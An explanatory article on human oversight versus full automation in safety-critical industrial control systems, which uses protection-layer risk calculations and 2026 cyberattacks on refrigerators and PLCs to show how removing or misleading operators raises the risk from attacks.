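# Fully automated decisions in safety-critical connected systems and the risk of deaths from cyberattack

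## What are safety-critical connected systems, and when is a decision fully automated?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misuse can injure or kill people. Water treatment plants, industrial refrigeration, power equipment, trains, cars and many medical devices are safety-critical. Most of them now rely on small computers that read sensors and drive machinery, and many of those computers exchange data over a network. An attacker may be able to use that network to control physical equipment from a distance. How much harm an attack causes depends partly on whether a person checks a command before it takes effect.

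Engineers use two overlapping terms for this technology. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The internet of things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors or actuators that exchange data or commands over a network. Ben Khelifa (2026), in *Cyber Security in IoT/IIoT and AI Integration*, notes that this network does not have to be the public internet, and traces the IoT to Kevin Ashton's 1999 proposal to track goods automatically with radio tags.

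OT is older, and most of it was originally isolated. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US standards agency NIST, early systems ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. Owners later adopted ordinary computers and network standards so they could access systems remotely and monitor production live. OT equipment commonly stays in use for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office computers, so old devices end up on new networks. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, 42% named unpatchable legacy equipment as their biggest cybersecurity risk (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026).

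### One control loop, step by step

A pump that fills a drinking-water tank might have to keep the water between two and four metres deep. A sensor in the tank measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The controller's program compares the reading with two stored target values, called setpoints. When the depth falls to two metres, the controller sends a start command to an actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, which here is the switch that powers the pump motor. When the sensor measures four metres, the controller sends a stop command.

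NIST classes this as a closed loop because the output (the water level) feeds back into the input. A pump on a timer would be an open loop, because it runs for its set hours whatever the depth. In manual mode, people control the system completely, so somebody has to watch the tank and work the switch.

Staff monitor the process on an operator display, or human-machine interface, which shows the depth, the state of the pump and past readings. They also use it to give commands and change setpoints. A water company may have dozens of such tanks, so a supervisory network links them to a control centre. This arrangement is usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one example in the NIST guide, the centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as required. Between polls, the controller at the tank runs the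 local process, and it can usually continue with its last setpoints if the link fails.

Loops can also sit inside other loops. A program at the control centre might forecast heavy demand for a hot weekend and raise the upper setpoint from 4 metres to 4.5. The controller at the tank then follows the new setpoint just as it followed the old one. Cycle times in these layers range from milliseconds to minutes.

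### What was always automatic, and what people used to decide

The inner loop has been automatic for decades. A float and a mechanical switch can do the same job without a computer, and nobody suggests that an operator should approve each start of the pump. NIST explains that many processes are automated because they need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably supply. A PLC on an assembly line may run without a central server or operator display, and with very little human involvement.

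Supervisory decisions, such as changing a setpoint, overriding an alarm or stopping the plant, come up less often than decisions inside the control loop, usually allow more time, and tend to draw on knowledge from outside the loop. An operator may know that a maintenance crew is inside an empty tank, or that a technician replaced the level sensor that morning and the readings have looked odd since, while the controller has only the depth reading. The NIST guide describes human oversight and control of a potentially dangerous process as essential in most safety-critical operations. It adds that complex systems such as air traffic control need human operators to make sure that each control action suits the larger objectives. This human check can be lost when software takes over a supervisory decision.

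### Three degrees of human involvement

Suppose the forecasting program has just calculated that the tank's upper setpoint should go from 4 metres to 4.5.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. The new value appears on the operator display, but the pump keeps stopping at 4 metres until someone accepts the change.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The program changes the setpoint, the pump starts filling the tank towards 4.5 metres, and an operator who knows of a crack near the top can restore the old value.

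Under full automation, the system decides and acts, and no one is in a position to intervene before the action takes effect. The program makes the same change at 3 a.m. at an unstaffed station, and someone reads about it in the log later that morning.

The software in the last two cases may be identical, because the difference depends on staffing and time. If the tank can overflow in four minutes and the operator looks at that screen every half hour, the operator is only nominally on the loop. The degree of automation also applies to each decision separately, rather than to the whole plant. One tank might have fully automated pump starts, setpoint changes that an operator monitors, and a high-level alarm that only a person may override.

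Sources use the term "human in the loop" differently. NIST's guide applies it to monitoring systems with no direct connection between sensor and actuator, where a person acts on the sensor's reading. For example, a sensor registers heat in a server room, and control-room staff switch on a spare air conditioner. The degree of automation can also change during an emergency. The guide recommends designs that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to manual operation, in which staff run the equipment by hand or from local controls.

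Full automation often protects people. Ben Khelifa describes the typical IoT sequence as sensing, analysing and acting, with a pre-programmed response that needs no human intervention, and gives the example of a factory system that shuts down an overheating machine. Sending data to a remote data centre and back takes time, so self-driving cars, industrial automation and smart medical devices often process it locally and act within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each decision.

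### Safety against accidents, security against adversaries

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that protects against accidents at the tank, and cybersecurity is the one that protects against adversaries. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, strictly distinguishes "safety", which refers to physical harm to people or property, from "security", which refers to properties of information such as its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

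Safety engineers start from failures they can foresee, such as a sensor that sticks or a motor that does not stop. They may guard against the worst of these with a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. When the process leaves safe limits, this system shuts it down and brings it to a safe state, the condition a system is meant to fall back to when something is wrong. At the tank, a simple version would be a second level switch that cuts power to the motor at 4.8 metres, whatever the controller commands.

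A second device makes an overflow much less likely if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the controller fails in a way that would overfill the tank once in ten years, and the backup switch fails on one demand in a hundred. If those failures are independent, the tank would overflow about once in a thousand years. But an attacker who wants an overflow can try to disable the switch first and then interfere with the controller. NIST therefore warns that redundancy may not be a sufficient countermeasure against a malicious attack. Safety instrumented systems used to be physically separate from the control system. Some newer designs exchange data with it or share a device with it, which gives operators more information but makes independence harder to assume.

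Safety and security can also conflict. A screen that locks after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but at a pumping station it could keep an operator from stopping the pump. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

### Four things an attacker can falsify

An attacker who reaches the tank's control system can falsify the sensor data, the control logic, the commands or the operator's display. The NIST guide's lists of threats and weaknesses include versions of all four.

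Spoofing feeds a controller false sensor data, but the controller still works as its engineers intended. If it receives a depth of 1.8 metres when the tank is full, it starts the pump. The operator's display normally uses the same reading, so the operator sees what looks like a pump correctly filling a low tank.

Control logic is the program inside the controller. If an attacker alters it so that the pump no longer stops at four metres, accurate sensor readings will not make the pump stop there. If the display is accurate, an attentive operator could still notice the water rising past the limit. The operator could also notice the effect of a false command, such as an order to start the pump or a new upper setpoint of six metres. In that case the sensor and the program both work correctly, but the controller carries out an instruction that no authorised person gave. Many OT protocols include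 no authentication, so a device often cannot check where an instruction came from.

Unlike tampering with the other components, falsifying the display does not affect the water directly, but it misleads the human on the loop, who relies on the display to decide when to intervene. According to NIST, attackers may do this to disguise unauthorised changes elsewhere or to prompt staff into inappropriate actions. If the display shows a steady three metres while the tank overflows, the operator has no reason to intervene. A false overflow alarm may lead the operator to shut off a town's supply.

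Attackers can also block the traffic, so that staff lose the ability to monitor or control the process. The pump may keep running during these attacks, but not necessarily as intended.

### How far AI has entered control

Automation and artificial intelligence differ, but the boundary depends on the definition. In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC count even ladder logic, the rule-based style of programming common in PLCs, as a non-learning form of AI. Their warnings focus on newer types, including large language models, agents that start actions by themselves, and machine learning models, which derive their behaviour from data. Predictive models typically run close to the process. Some modern controllers use small pre-trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads, while models at higher levels of the system forecast maintenance or recommend actions to operators. Language models mostly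 run in business systems, using data exported from the plant, and the agencies say these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

The risk changes once an AI system can send values back to the equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for operational technology (OT) automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could.

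That last figure arises because such a setup typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the vendor of the automation equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. An attacker who took over the path could move a setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or change it faster than the process can absorb. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checks between the AI and the controller for this reason.

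A program can have write access without being fully automated, for example if it sends a new setpoint only after an operator approves it. Multiplying 37% by 26% also does not give the share of industrial organisations that let AI write to their controllers, because the first figure includes pilots and the second covers only operational deployments.

The sample also calls for some caution. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announced the results, describes them as data from industrial organisations across critical infrastructure sectors. It acknowledges a sponsor and lists as co-presenter the product marketing director of OPSWAT, a security vendor. Neither the announcement nor the news report gives the number of respondents. If 200 organisations had answered and 37% of them had such AI in operation, the 26% would represent about 19 organisations, with a margin of error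 of roughly ten percentage points either way. That margin assumes a random sample, but people who answer a security trainer's survey probably think about security more than most.

Answers also depend on who is asked. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) describes a separate SANS survey in which every industrial security chief who responded expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its office IT, and 62% were counting on manual controls as a temporary measure. Of 696 practitioners, the people who would work those controls, 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The questions were not identical, but the gap is wide enough to make any self-reported figure about plant capabilities look uncertain.

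Other surveys also suggest that adoption is early and poorly documented. Help Net Security reports that 19% of respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey used AI across four or more operational areas, such as process optimisation and predictive maintenance. A vendor-sponsored study by Takepoint Research, announced in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), found that 11.9% of respondents had a formal, reviewed inventory of the AI decisions that directly affect physical equipment, safety or continued operation. None of these figures measures how many safety-critical decisions now take effect without a person, but they make it likely that a fair number of owners could not say how many do so in their own plants.

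## Why can a cyberattack do more harm when no person checks the decision?

A cyberattack on a control system injures people only if a chain of events is completed, and a person can sometimes interrupt it. Engineers can roughly estimate how much that person reduces the risk with a method they already use for ordinary accidents. The estimate depends heavily on how much time the person has to respond and whether they can see the problem and act without the equipment under attack.

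### From intrusion to injury

Suppose the tank from the earlier examples holds petrol instead of drinking water. An intruder reaches the control network and sends a command to keep filling the tank past its safe level. The intruder may also raise the level at which the alarm sounds, send staff a false reading or interfere with the safety instrumented system. The petrol overflows, its vapour spreads, something ignites it, and the explosion injures people nearby. NIST warns that altering commands or alarm thresholds, or interfering with safety systems, could endanger human life.

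The last steps depend partly on where people happen to be. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) set out planning rules for sites similar to the Buncefield depot in England, where about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed in 2005 before the vapour ignited and exploded. Assessors should assume that everyone within 250 metres of the tank would die, unless they are in a building designed to withstand such a blast. Between 250 and 400 metres, deaths are unlikely.

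*Cyber security*, a web page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns that cyber threats to control systems may lead to undetected faults and ultimately to a higher risk of a major accident. If nobody detects the fault, only automatic and physical safeguards can prevent a harmful command from causing an explosion.

### What a person can add

A person can notice problems that the software misses. If a tank was due to receive 20 cubic metres, an operator may realise that the pump has run long enough to deliver 30, even though no reading has crossed a limit.

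Aviation research provides some evidence that people notice cyberattacks. *Safety vs. Security* (2019), a paper on attacks against aircraft systems, describes an earlier simulator study in which researchers inserted several attacks on navigation and flight management systems into one flight. The pilots identified most of the attacks but missed some. In another study, pilots were less able to monitor the flight during attacks on ground-based navigation systems, although warnings helped. Pilots watch one aircraft closely, so a control-room operator responsible for dozens of tanks would probably notice less.

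An operator can also refuse an unsafe setpoint, but not if an intruder bypasses the approval screen by sending commands straight to the controller. A physical block is more dependable. For example, NIST advises owners to leave the key on controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except when staff are programming them.

An independent check helps when the display may be false. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check the output of AI systems against alternative sensors, such as separate temperature or voltage readings, and against their own senses. At the tank, an operator could read a mechanical gauge or smell the petrol. The agencies also advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

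Finally, staff can recover by hand. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, issued in May 2025 by CISA, the FBI and two other US government bodies, describes the ability to return to manual controls as vital immediately after an incident, and urges owners to practise it. But an attack may also take away what staff need to do this. Butcher (2019), in *Cyber Security*, a presentation by an HSE inspector, points out that phones, radios, electronic work permits and procedure databases are exposed too. For example, a manual valve is of limited use if the only instructions for closing it are on a server that no longer works.

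### When there is enough time

A person can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

where the time to harm runs from the unsafe command to the first injury or irreversible damage. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, a conference paper by two process safety consultants, give essentially this condition for ordinary accidents, with diagnosis as a separate step. The Process Safety Leadership Group starts the clock when the alarm sounds and stops it when the process passes the point of no return. If an attacker has silenced the alarm, though, much of the available time may pass before anyone knows there is a problem.

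A tank with 60 cubic metres of free space that is filling at 2 cubic metres a minute will overflow after 30 minutes. If an alarm alerts the operator after 5 minutes, and they need 10 minutes to work out what is wrong and another 10 to reach the valve and close it, the flow stops after 25 minutes. If an attacker silences the alarm and the operator discovers the problem after 15 minutes, the same response stops the flow after 35 minutes, by which time 10 cubic metres have spilled.

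Bridges and Clark note that some manual valves take several operators more than an hour to close, so they want sites to check closing times in the field. With such a valve, the tank would overflow however quickly the operator noticed the problem.

Alarm settings allow time for staff to respond. In one worked example from the Process Safety Leadership Group, a large tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and staff need five minutes to stop the flow after a high-level alarm. In that time, 100 cubic metres enter the tank and raise the level by 20 centimetres, so the alarm is set 20 centimetres below the level that triggers an automatic shutdown. An intruder who raised the alarm setting by 20 centimetres would remove all five minutes of response time.

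A driver has far less time to intervene. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before the brakes engage. If an attack stops the car's automated driving system from detecting a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead, the car hits the lorry at full speed before the driver can brake.

At 100 metres from the lorry, the driver still cannot avoid the crash but can make it less severe. The car travels 45 metres while the driver reacts. If the brakes then slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs another 64 metres to stop, or 109 in total. It would therefore hit the lorry at about 11 metres a second instead of 30. We can use the timing condition to judge whether a person can prevent the harm altogether, but a response that comes too late for that can still save lives.

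Removing the human check increases the danger most in slow processes, such as filling, heating and chemical dosing. In a sudden emergency on a motorway, a person may be able to do little even if they are paying attention, so protection has to come mostly from the machine's design.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified method for estimating how often an accident will happen, to the nearest factor of ten. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident even if the other safeguards fail. Bridges and Clark require each layer to be independent of the initial fault and the other layers, capable of stopping the accident in time, properly maintained, and backed by evidence for its claimed failure rate.

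The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × ...

Consider a pressure vessel at a chemical plant. A fault in its control loop can drive the pressure too high, and three layers can prevent an explosion: an operator who responds to an alarm, a safety instrumented system that cuts off the heat, and a spring-loaded relief valve that opens under pressure. Kenexis, in *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course from an engineering consultancy, gives typical values for all of them. The control loop fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails 1 time in 10, a safety instrumented system of middling grade 1 time in 100, and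 the relief valve 1 time in 100. The accident frequency is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

or one in a million. Without the operator, it is one in 100,000. The example targets in the course are one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills one person, and one in a million for an accident that kills several. So if an explosion could kill several people, the vessel meets the target with the operator and misses it without.

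The 1-in-10 figure for the operator assumes good conditions. Bridges and Clark estimate that an operator fails about 1 time in 20 under the best conditions, which analysts normally round up to 1 in 10. Bridges and Clark also assume that an operator is certain to fail unless the site has provided training and frequent enough practice in the response. Kenexis counts the operator as a safeguard only where there is an audible or visible alarm at a continuously staffed position, with procedures, training and about 20 minutes to respond.

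On these numbers, an owner could easily replace the operator with a better safety instrumented system. One that fails 1 time in 1,000 would bring the accident frequency back to one in a million with nobody watching. In the course's example of a distillation column, the operator gets no credit, and a new automatic shutdown provides the hundredfold reduction in risk that the column still needs. If equipment failed only by chance, LOPA would give little reason to require a person.

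### What an attack does to the calculation

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In the presentation *Cybersecurity*, Purewal (2018), another HSE inspector, explains that traditional designs assumed all the layers were very unlikely to fail at once, and that risk assessments did not treat malicious intent as credible. Purewal also notes that accidents result more often from common causes or poor management than from coincidence, so the assumption about the layers was already optimistic. A cyberattack adds another common cause. Butcher describes cyber threats as both a new way to start an accident and a way for the existing protection to fail.

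Where a data link joins the control system and the safety system, an attacker who has taken over one may reach the other. For a laboratory reactor, *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) estimates a 3.3% chance that a direct attack on the controller succeeds, and a 28% chance that an attacker who already controls the safety system can reach the controller from there.

Suppose that crossing the link in the other direction is equally likely, and that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying the two direct probabilities gives a 0.033% chance that an attacker compromises both systems. The formula from Tantawy and colleagues also includes the routes across the link and gives about 1.2%, or 37 times as much.

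Suppose an attack hits the pressure vessel 0.01 times a year, or once in a century. It drives up the pressure and disables the controller, the alarms and the safety instrumented system together. Only the relief valve, which has no computer, still works. Multiplying the attack frequency by the valve's 0.01 chance of failing gives 0.0001 accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years. That is a hundred times the frequency from ordinary faults with an operator present.

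An operator with an independent gauge still fails 1 time in 10, but cuts this to 1 in 100,000. An operator who relies on the falsified display does not count as protection, because the attack has disabled that layer too. The table gives the expected number of accidents per million years of operation.

| Arrangement | From ordinary faults | From attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 10 | 100 | 110 |
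| No operator, safety system ten times more reliable | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Operator who relies on the falsified display | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Operator with an independent gauge | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The better safety system makes up for the missing operator when faults are random, but it gives almost no protection against attacks, because the attacker switches it off however reliable it is. Tantawy and colleagues show more generally that once the probability of a successful attack on the safety system passes a certain limit, no improvement to its hardware is enough to meet the target. The table also shows that an operator with only the normal display helps about as much as a better safety system, and much less than an operator with a gauge.

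The operator needs more than the gauge. The Process Safety Leadership Group divides an alarm layer into a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator, and a final element, such as a valve, that makes the process safe. For the layer to be fully independent, none of these parts may be shared with the initial fault or with another layer. If the operator reads the true pressure but can only cut the heat through the compromised controller, the layer fails. The operator also needs a reason to look at the gauge, such as the gauge having its own alarm or inspection rounds at intervals shorter than the time to harm.

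The attack rate of 0.01 a year is an assumption. Butcher calls the likelihood of cyberattack "not predictable", and Tantawy and colleagues note that there are no agreed data on attack probabilities to compare with equipment failure data. For the vessel with no operator, though, attacks cause more accidents than ordinary faults if they succeed more than once in 1,000 years. It is hard to be confident that attacks on any networked plant would succeed less often than that.

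The relief valve may be less reliable than the calculation assumes. Kenexis counts a relief valve as protection only if it is large enough for the particular hazard. Designers size the valve for the faults they foresee, but an attacker might create a worse condition. The chance of failure would then be higher than 1 in 100, and the operator would matter more.

### Many devices that take commands from one source

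The example so far has involved a single vessel, but connected devices are often deployed in large numbers, with identical software and a single source of commands or updates. This changes how failures are distributed, even if the average stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 identical drug infusion pumps take their dose limits from one server. Each pump has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous fault each year, so on average one pump fails a year. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is roughly one in ten million. Now suppose the pumps never fail on their own, but once in 1,000 years an attacker takes over the server and sends all of them a dangerous limit. The long-run average is still one failure a year, but all 1,000 failures happen at once.

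A nurse who notices one faulty pump can switch it off and fetch another. If 1,000 pumps in a hospital fail at once, there may not be enough nurses to check every patient in time, or any safe pumps to fetch. When pumps fail independently, the first failure may also lead the manufacturer to investigate before many more occur, but an investigation that starts after a simultaneous failure is too late to prevent it.

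People can break this pattern by making separate decisions. If each ward tries the new limits on one pump before accepting them for the rest, a bad command may not spread beyond the first ward. But people can also fail together. Bridges and Clark assume that if one member of a work group makes the initial mistake, nobody else in the group, including the supervisor, counts as a protection layer, because colleagues come to trust each other. Many approvals also add little protection if everyone approves because the message came from the usual server.

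Attackers can sometimes reach many devices without a shared server. CISA warns that they use "simple, repeatable, and scalable toolsets" against industrial equipment on the public internet. This warning supports the concern about scale, but it falls well short of showing that anyone could disable a whole fleet at once.

### Weighing fewer accidents against worse attacks

The main argument for full automation is that people make mistakes every day, while successful attacks are rare. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a weekly task in which a person makes a particular error 1 time in 100. That is 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year, or about one every two years. For a daily task, Kenexis suggests one error a year, ten times the failure rate of an automatic control loop.

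This can be added to the pressure vessel example. Suppose workers originally controlled the vessel by hand and made one dangerous error a year, and an attacker had no networked controls with which to start an accident. The safety instrumented system and the relief valve were in place, each with a 0.01 probability of failing when needed. The calculation gives no credit for the workers' team catching its own mistakes. The accident frequency was therefore 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or 100 per million years. Full automation reduces accidents from everyday faults to 10 per million years, so it prevents 90 accidents per million years.

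Attacks cancel some or all of that gain. One successful attack per century adds 100 accidents per million years, which brings the fully automated vessel to 110, slightly more than the hand-operated vessel's 100. The two are equally safe at about one successful attack every 110 years, and full automation is safer if attacks are rarer than that.

Automation supervised by an operator with an independent gauge has 11 accidents per million years, fewer than either full automation or manual control. It remains safer than manual control unless attacks succeed more often than about once in ten years. These figures therefore favor keeping a person to supervise the automation over returning to manual control.

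The result also depends on how often people perform the task. Kenexis gives an error rate of only 0.1 a year for a monthly task, the same as for a control loop. Automating that task would not reduce accidents in this example, so any added risk of attack would make the plant less safe.

Full automation compares less favourably when many vessels take commands from the same source. Suppose a company has 100 of these vessels. If each has its own isolated network, it takes about 0.9 successful attacks a year across the company to cancel the benefit of automation. If one server commands all 100, one successful attack in about 110 years is enough.

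To compare the risks in deaths instead of accidents, multiply each side by the number of people it would kill. Full automation lowers the expected number of deaths if

everyday accidents prevented per year × deaths in each > successful attacks per year × extra deaths in each

Everyday errors are frequent enough to count, so the left side can be estimated from experience. The attack rate on the right is largely a guess, but an owner can still calculate the break-even rate and judge whether attacks on that system are likely to be rarer.

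Societies often treat one large disaster as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, a difference that expected deaths don't capture. Under a British criterion for major industrial sites, which the Process Safety Leadership Group cites, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills 50 people causes an average of one death per century.

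Suppose that 5% of the patients on faulty infusion pumps would die. Independent faults and the attack on the server would then each cause an average of one death every 20 years. But the attack would kill 50 people at once, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If the industrial criterion applied to hospitals, that chance would be five times the limit.

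## What have attackers done where operators were absent or misled?

The pressure vessel calculation assumed that one attacker could silence the alarms, falsify the display and disable the safety system. Attackers have done each of these things to working equipment. In France in 2026, they heated shop refrigerators at night, when hardly anyone was there to notice. In the United States the same year, and in Iran more than a decade earlier, staff were present but had false or missing information. At a Saudi plant in 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system itself. Officials and investigators have reported no injuries from any of the four attacks, so they provide evidence only about damaged equipment, spoiled goods and lost protection.

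### France, October 2026: refrigerators that heated overnight

Frost builds up on the cooling coil of a refrigerator or freezer, so the controller regularly stops cooling and warms the coil to melt the frost. In French supermarkets this usually takes about two hours a day, according to Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026). On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers remotely changed the settings at about 700 sites so that defrosting had no time limit and could reach 50°C. They also switched off the alerts that temperature probes send above a certain threshold, according to a statement by Paris prosecutor Laure Beccuau in Blick's *Des hackers iraniens soupçonnés d'avoir ciblé des supermarchés*.

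The controllers accepted all this as ordinary instructions, and nobody had to approve the new settings. Warming the coil is part of the controllers' normal operation, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers fed them false readings or rewrote their programs. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told senators that the attackers had exploited basic failings, such as weak passwords and refrigeration equipment connected directly to the internet (reported in Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*).

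Refrigeration technicians can normally monitor and adjust the refrigerators remotely, including when an alarm goes off at night, as KultureGeek's *Des frigos à 50 degrés* (2026) explains. These technicians were on the loop, but they depended on alerts that the attackers had turned off. Some shop employees discovered the damage only when they came in the next morning. The owner of the Intermarché chain reported equipment at 50°C for six hours, according to Diario TI's *Un ataque informático rompe la cadena de frío en supermercados de Francia* (2026).

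Six hours is long by the standards of the timing condition. If a separate thermometer with its own alarm had woken a technician after 30 minutes, and the technician had taken an hour to reach the shop and cut the power, the heating would have lasted an hour and a half instead of six hours. That might still have been too late to save the ice cream. As with the infusion pumps, the same response would have been much harder at 700 sites at once, because a firm that staffs its night shift for one or two breakdowns cannot send someone to dozens of shops before morning.

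Two supermarkets in Alsace lost about €270,000 between them, KultureGeek reports. At the same average loss, all 700 sites would have lost about €95 million, but that is probably too high because the victims included small butchers. One supermarket owner put the national cost at up to tens of millions of euros, according to Reuters' reporting in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

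Fires were the more serious danger to people. French authorities counted at least 15 and Beccuau spoke of about 20, so between 2% and 3% of the sites had one. Beccuau mentioned no injuries when summarising the damage, though the suspected offences include causing damage by means dangerous to people. The timing probably reduced the danger, because most of the shops would have been closed. That let the heating continue for hours, but it also kept customers and staff away from the fires. If the fires had been in hospitals or blocks of flats, people would have been asleep nearby.

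It is not clear how the fires started or why the other 97% of sites had none. Some refrigerators may have had a thermal cut-out, a simple switch that disconnects the heater regardless of the controller's commands. Others may have had less flammable material near the heater. If cut-outs prevented fires at hundreds of sites, that would be good evidence for protection that needs neither a network nor a person.

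Much smaller attacks had already given owners some warning that refrigeration controllers could be targets. Diario TI notes that Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer of many of the controllers in the later attack, had described attacks in 2022 on refrigeration at 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel.

### Who attacked the refrigerators?

On 9 November, France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre blamed the fridge cyberattacks on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The centre brings together the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the military's cyber command and the intelligence services. It also found that the unit had simultaneously targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, causing moderate disruption (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*).

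To support the accusation, the French authorities said they had traced the digital infrastructure behind the sabotage to the unit, matched the intrusions to its earlier operations, and found traces of Farsi. Beccuau said some internet addresses also led to devices in Iran. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026), the unit had surveyed industrial systems in France and elsewhere on a large scale in April, and a propaganda outlet associated with it publicised the operation by 13 October.

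Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest, because anyone can leave Farsi text in a tool and, as Clubic points out, an attacker can disguise an internet address. The link to known infrastructure is harder to fake, but outsiders cannot check it, and Reuters could not establish exactly how France reached its conclusion. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attacks at least two weeks before the report, which gives the finding some support from outside the French government.

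Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusations on 10 November as "baseless and one-sided", according to Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026). Iran still looks likely to be responsible, but the settings and alerts would have had the same effect inside the refrigerators whoever changed them.

A second wave on 1 and 2 November hit more than 100 establishments in at least 11 European countries, including sites of the French blood service. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* links both waves to Iranian state actors. When France announced its accusation, it had not linked the second wave to them, and La Gazette France's *La France fourbit sa riposte contre l'Iran après la cyberattaque* noted that nobody had officially established who was responsible. The Pentagon is also investigating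 a suspected cyberattack after refrigerators failed in August at half a dozen or more shops on US military bases, but Reuters found no established link to the European attacks.

### United States, 2026: controllers without their safety logic

Anyone who opened one of the French refrigerators would have noticed the heat, but the changes US agencies found in industrial controllers the same year were much harder to notice because the equipment could keep running normally.

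*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026) reports that, since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had disrupted controllers in water and wastewater systems, energy, and government facilities. The attackers connected to controllers on the public internet and altered their project files, which hold a controller's program and settings. Seven agencies published the joint advisory (AA26-097A) on 7 April and updated it on 22 July.

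At one victim, the new project file kept the existing logic for equipment downstream but added logic that overrode the instructions that kept operation within safe limits. A comparable change at the drinking-water tank would still let the pump start at two metres as usual, but would remove the rule that stops it at a dangerous level. An operator who checked on an ordinary day would see a working pump and a normal water level.

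The agencies also report that changes to project files disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without operators being alerted. The attackers manipulated data on operator displays as well. The controller accepted the altered program, and staff could no longer rely on the displays or alarms to reveal a problem with it.

The pressure vessel gives a rough idea of how much protection such a change could remove. Suppose an attacker disables the alarm and the safety instrumented system but leaves the ordinary control loop and the relief valve alone. The control loop still develops a dangerous fault 0.1 times a year, and the relief valve still fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency becomes

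0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

or one in 1,000, compared with one in a million when every layer works. The vessel is now a thousand times more dangerous, but if staff find the altered logic after a month, the chance that it exploded during that month is only about 1 in 12,000.

Most plants in this condition would run without an accident until someone found the problem, so the absence of reported accidents among a few victims is weak evidence of how dangerous the changes were. The danger would be much more immediate if the attackers also pushed the process out of its safe range, as in the earlier vessel example.

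In this case, the agencies report that some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. They do not identify the plant where the safety instructions were overridden, or say how its staff discovered the change or how long it had been in place. They also do not make clear whether any process became unsafe or only could have. Relief valves, backup switches or alert staff may have limited the harm, or the plants may not have needed the protection while it was missing.

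An earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, was easier to spot because the attackers put an ideological message on operator displays. The group, called CyberAv3ngers, compromised at least 75 devices and replaced valid control logic on them. A defaced screen deprives staff of information, but they can see that something is wrong and switch to manual operation or call for help.

*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks, 30 November 2026) traces the group's move from these defacements to manipulating safety controls. The group targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. French and US authorities treat CyberAv3ngers and Shahid Kaveh as the same group, so the people who allegedly heated the refrigerators may also have altered the American controllers.

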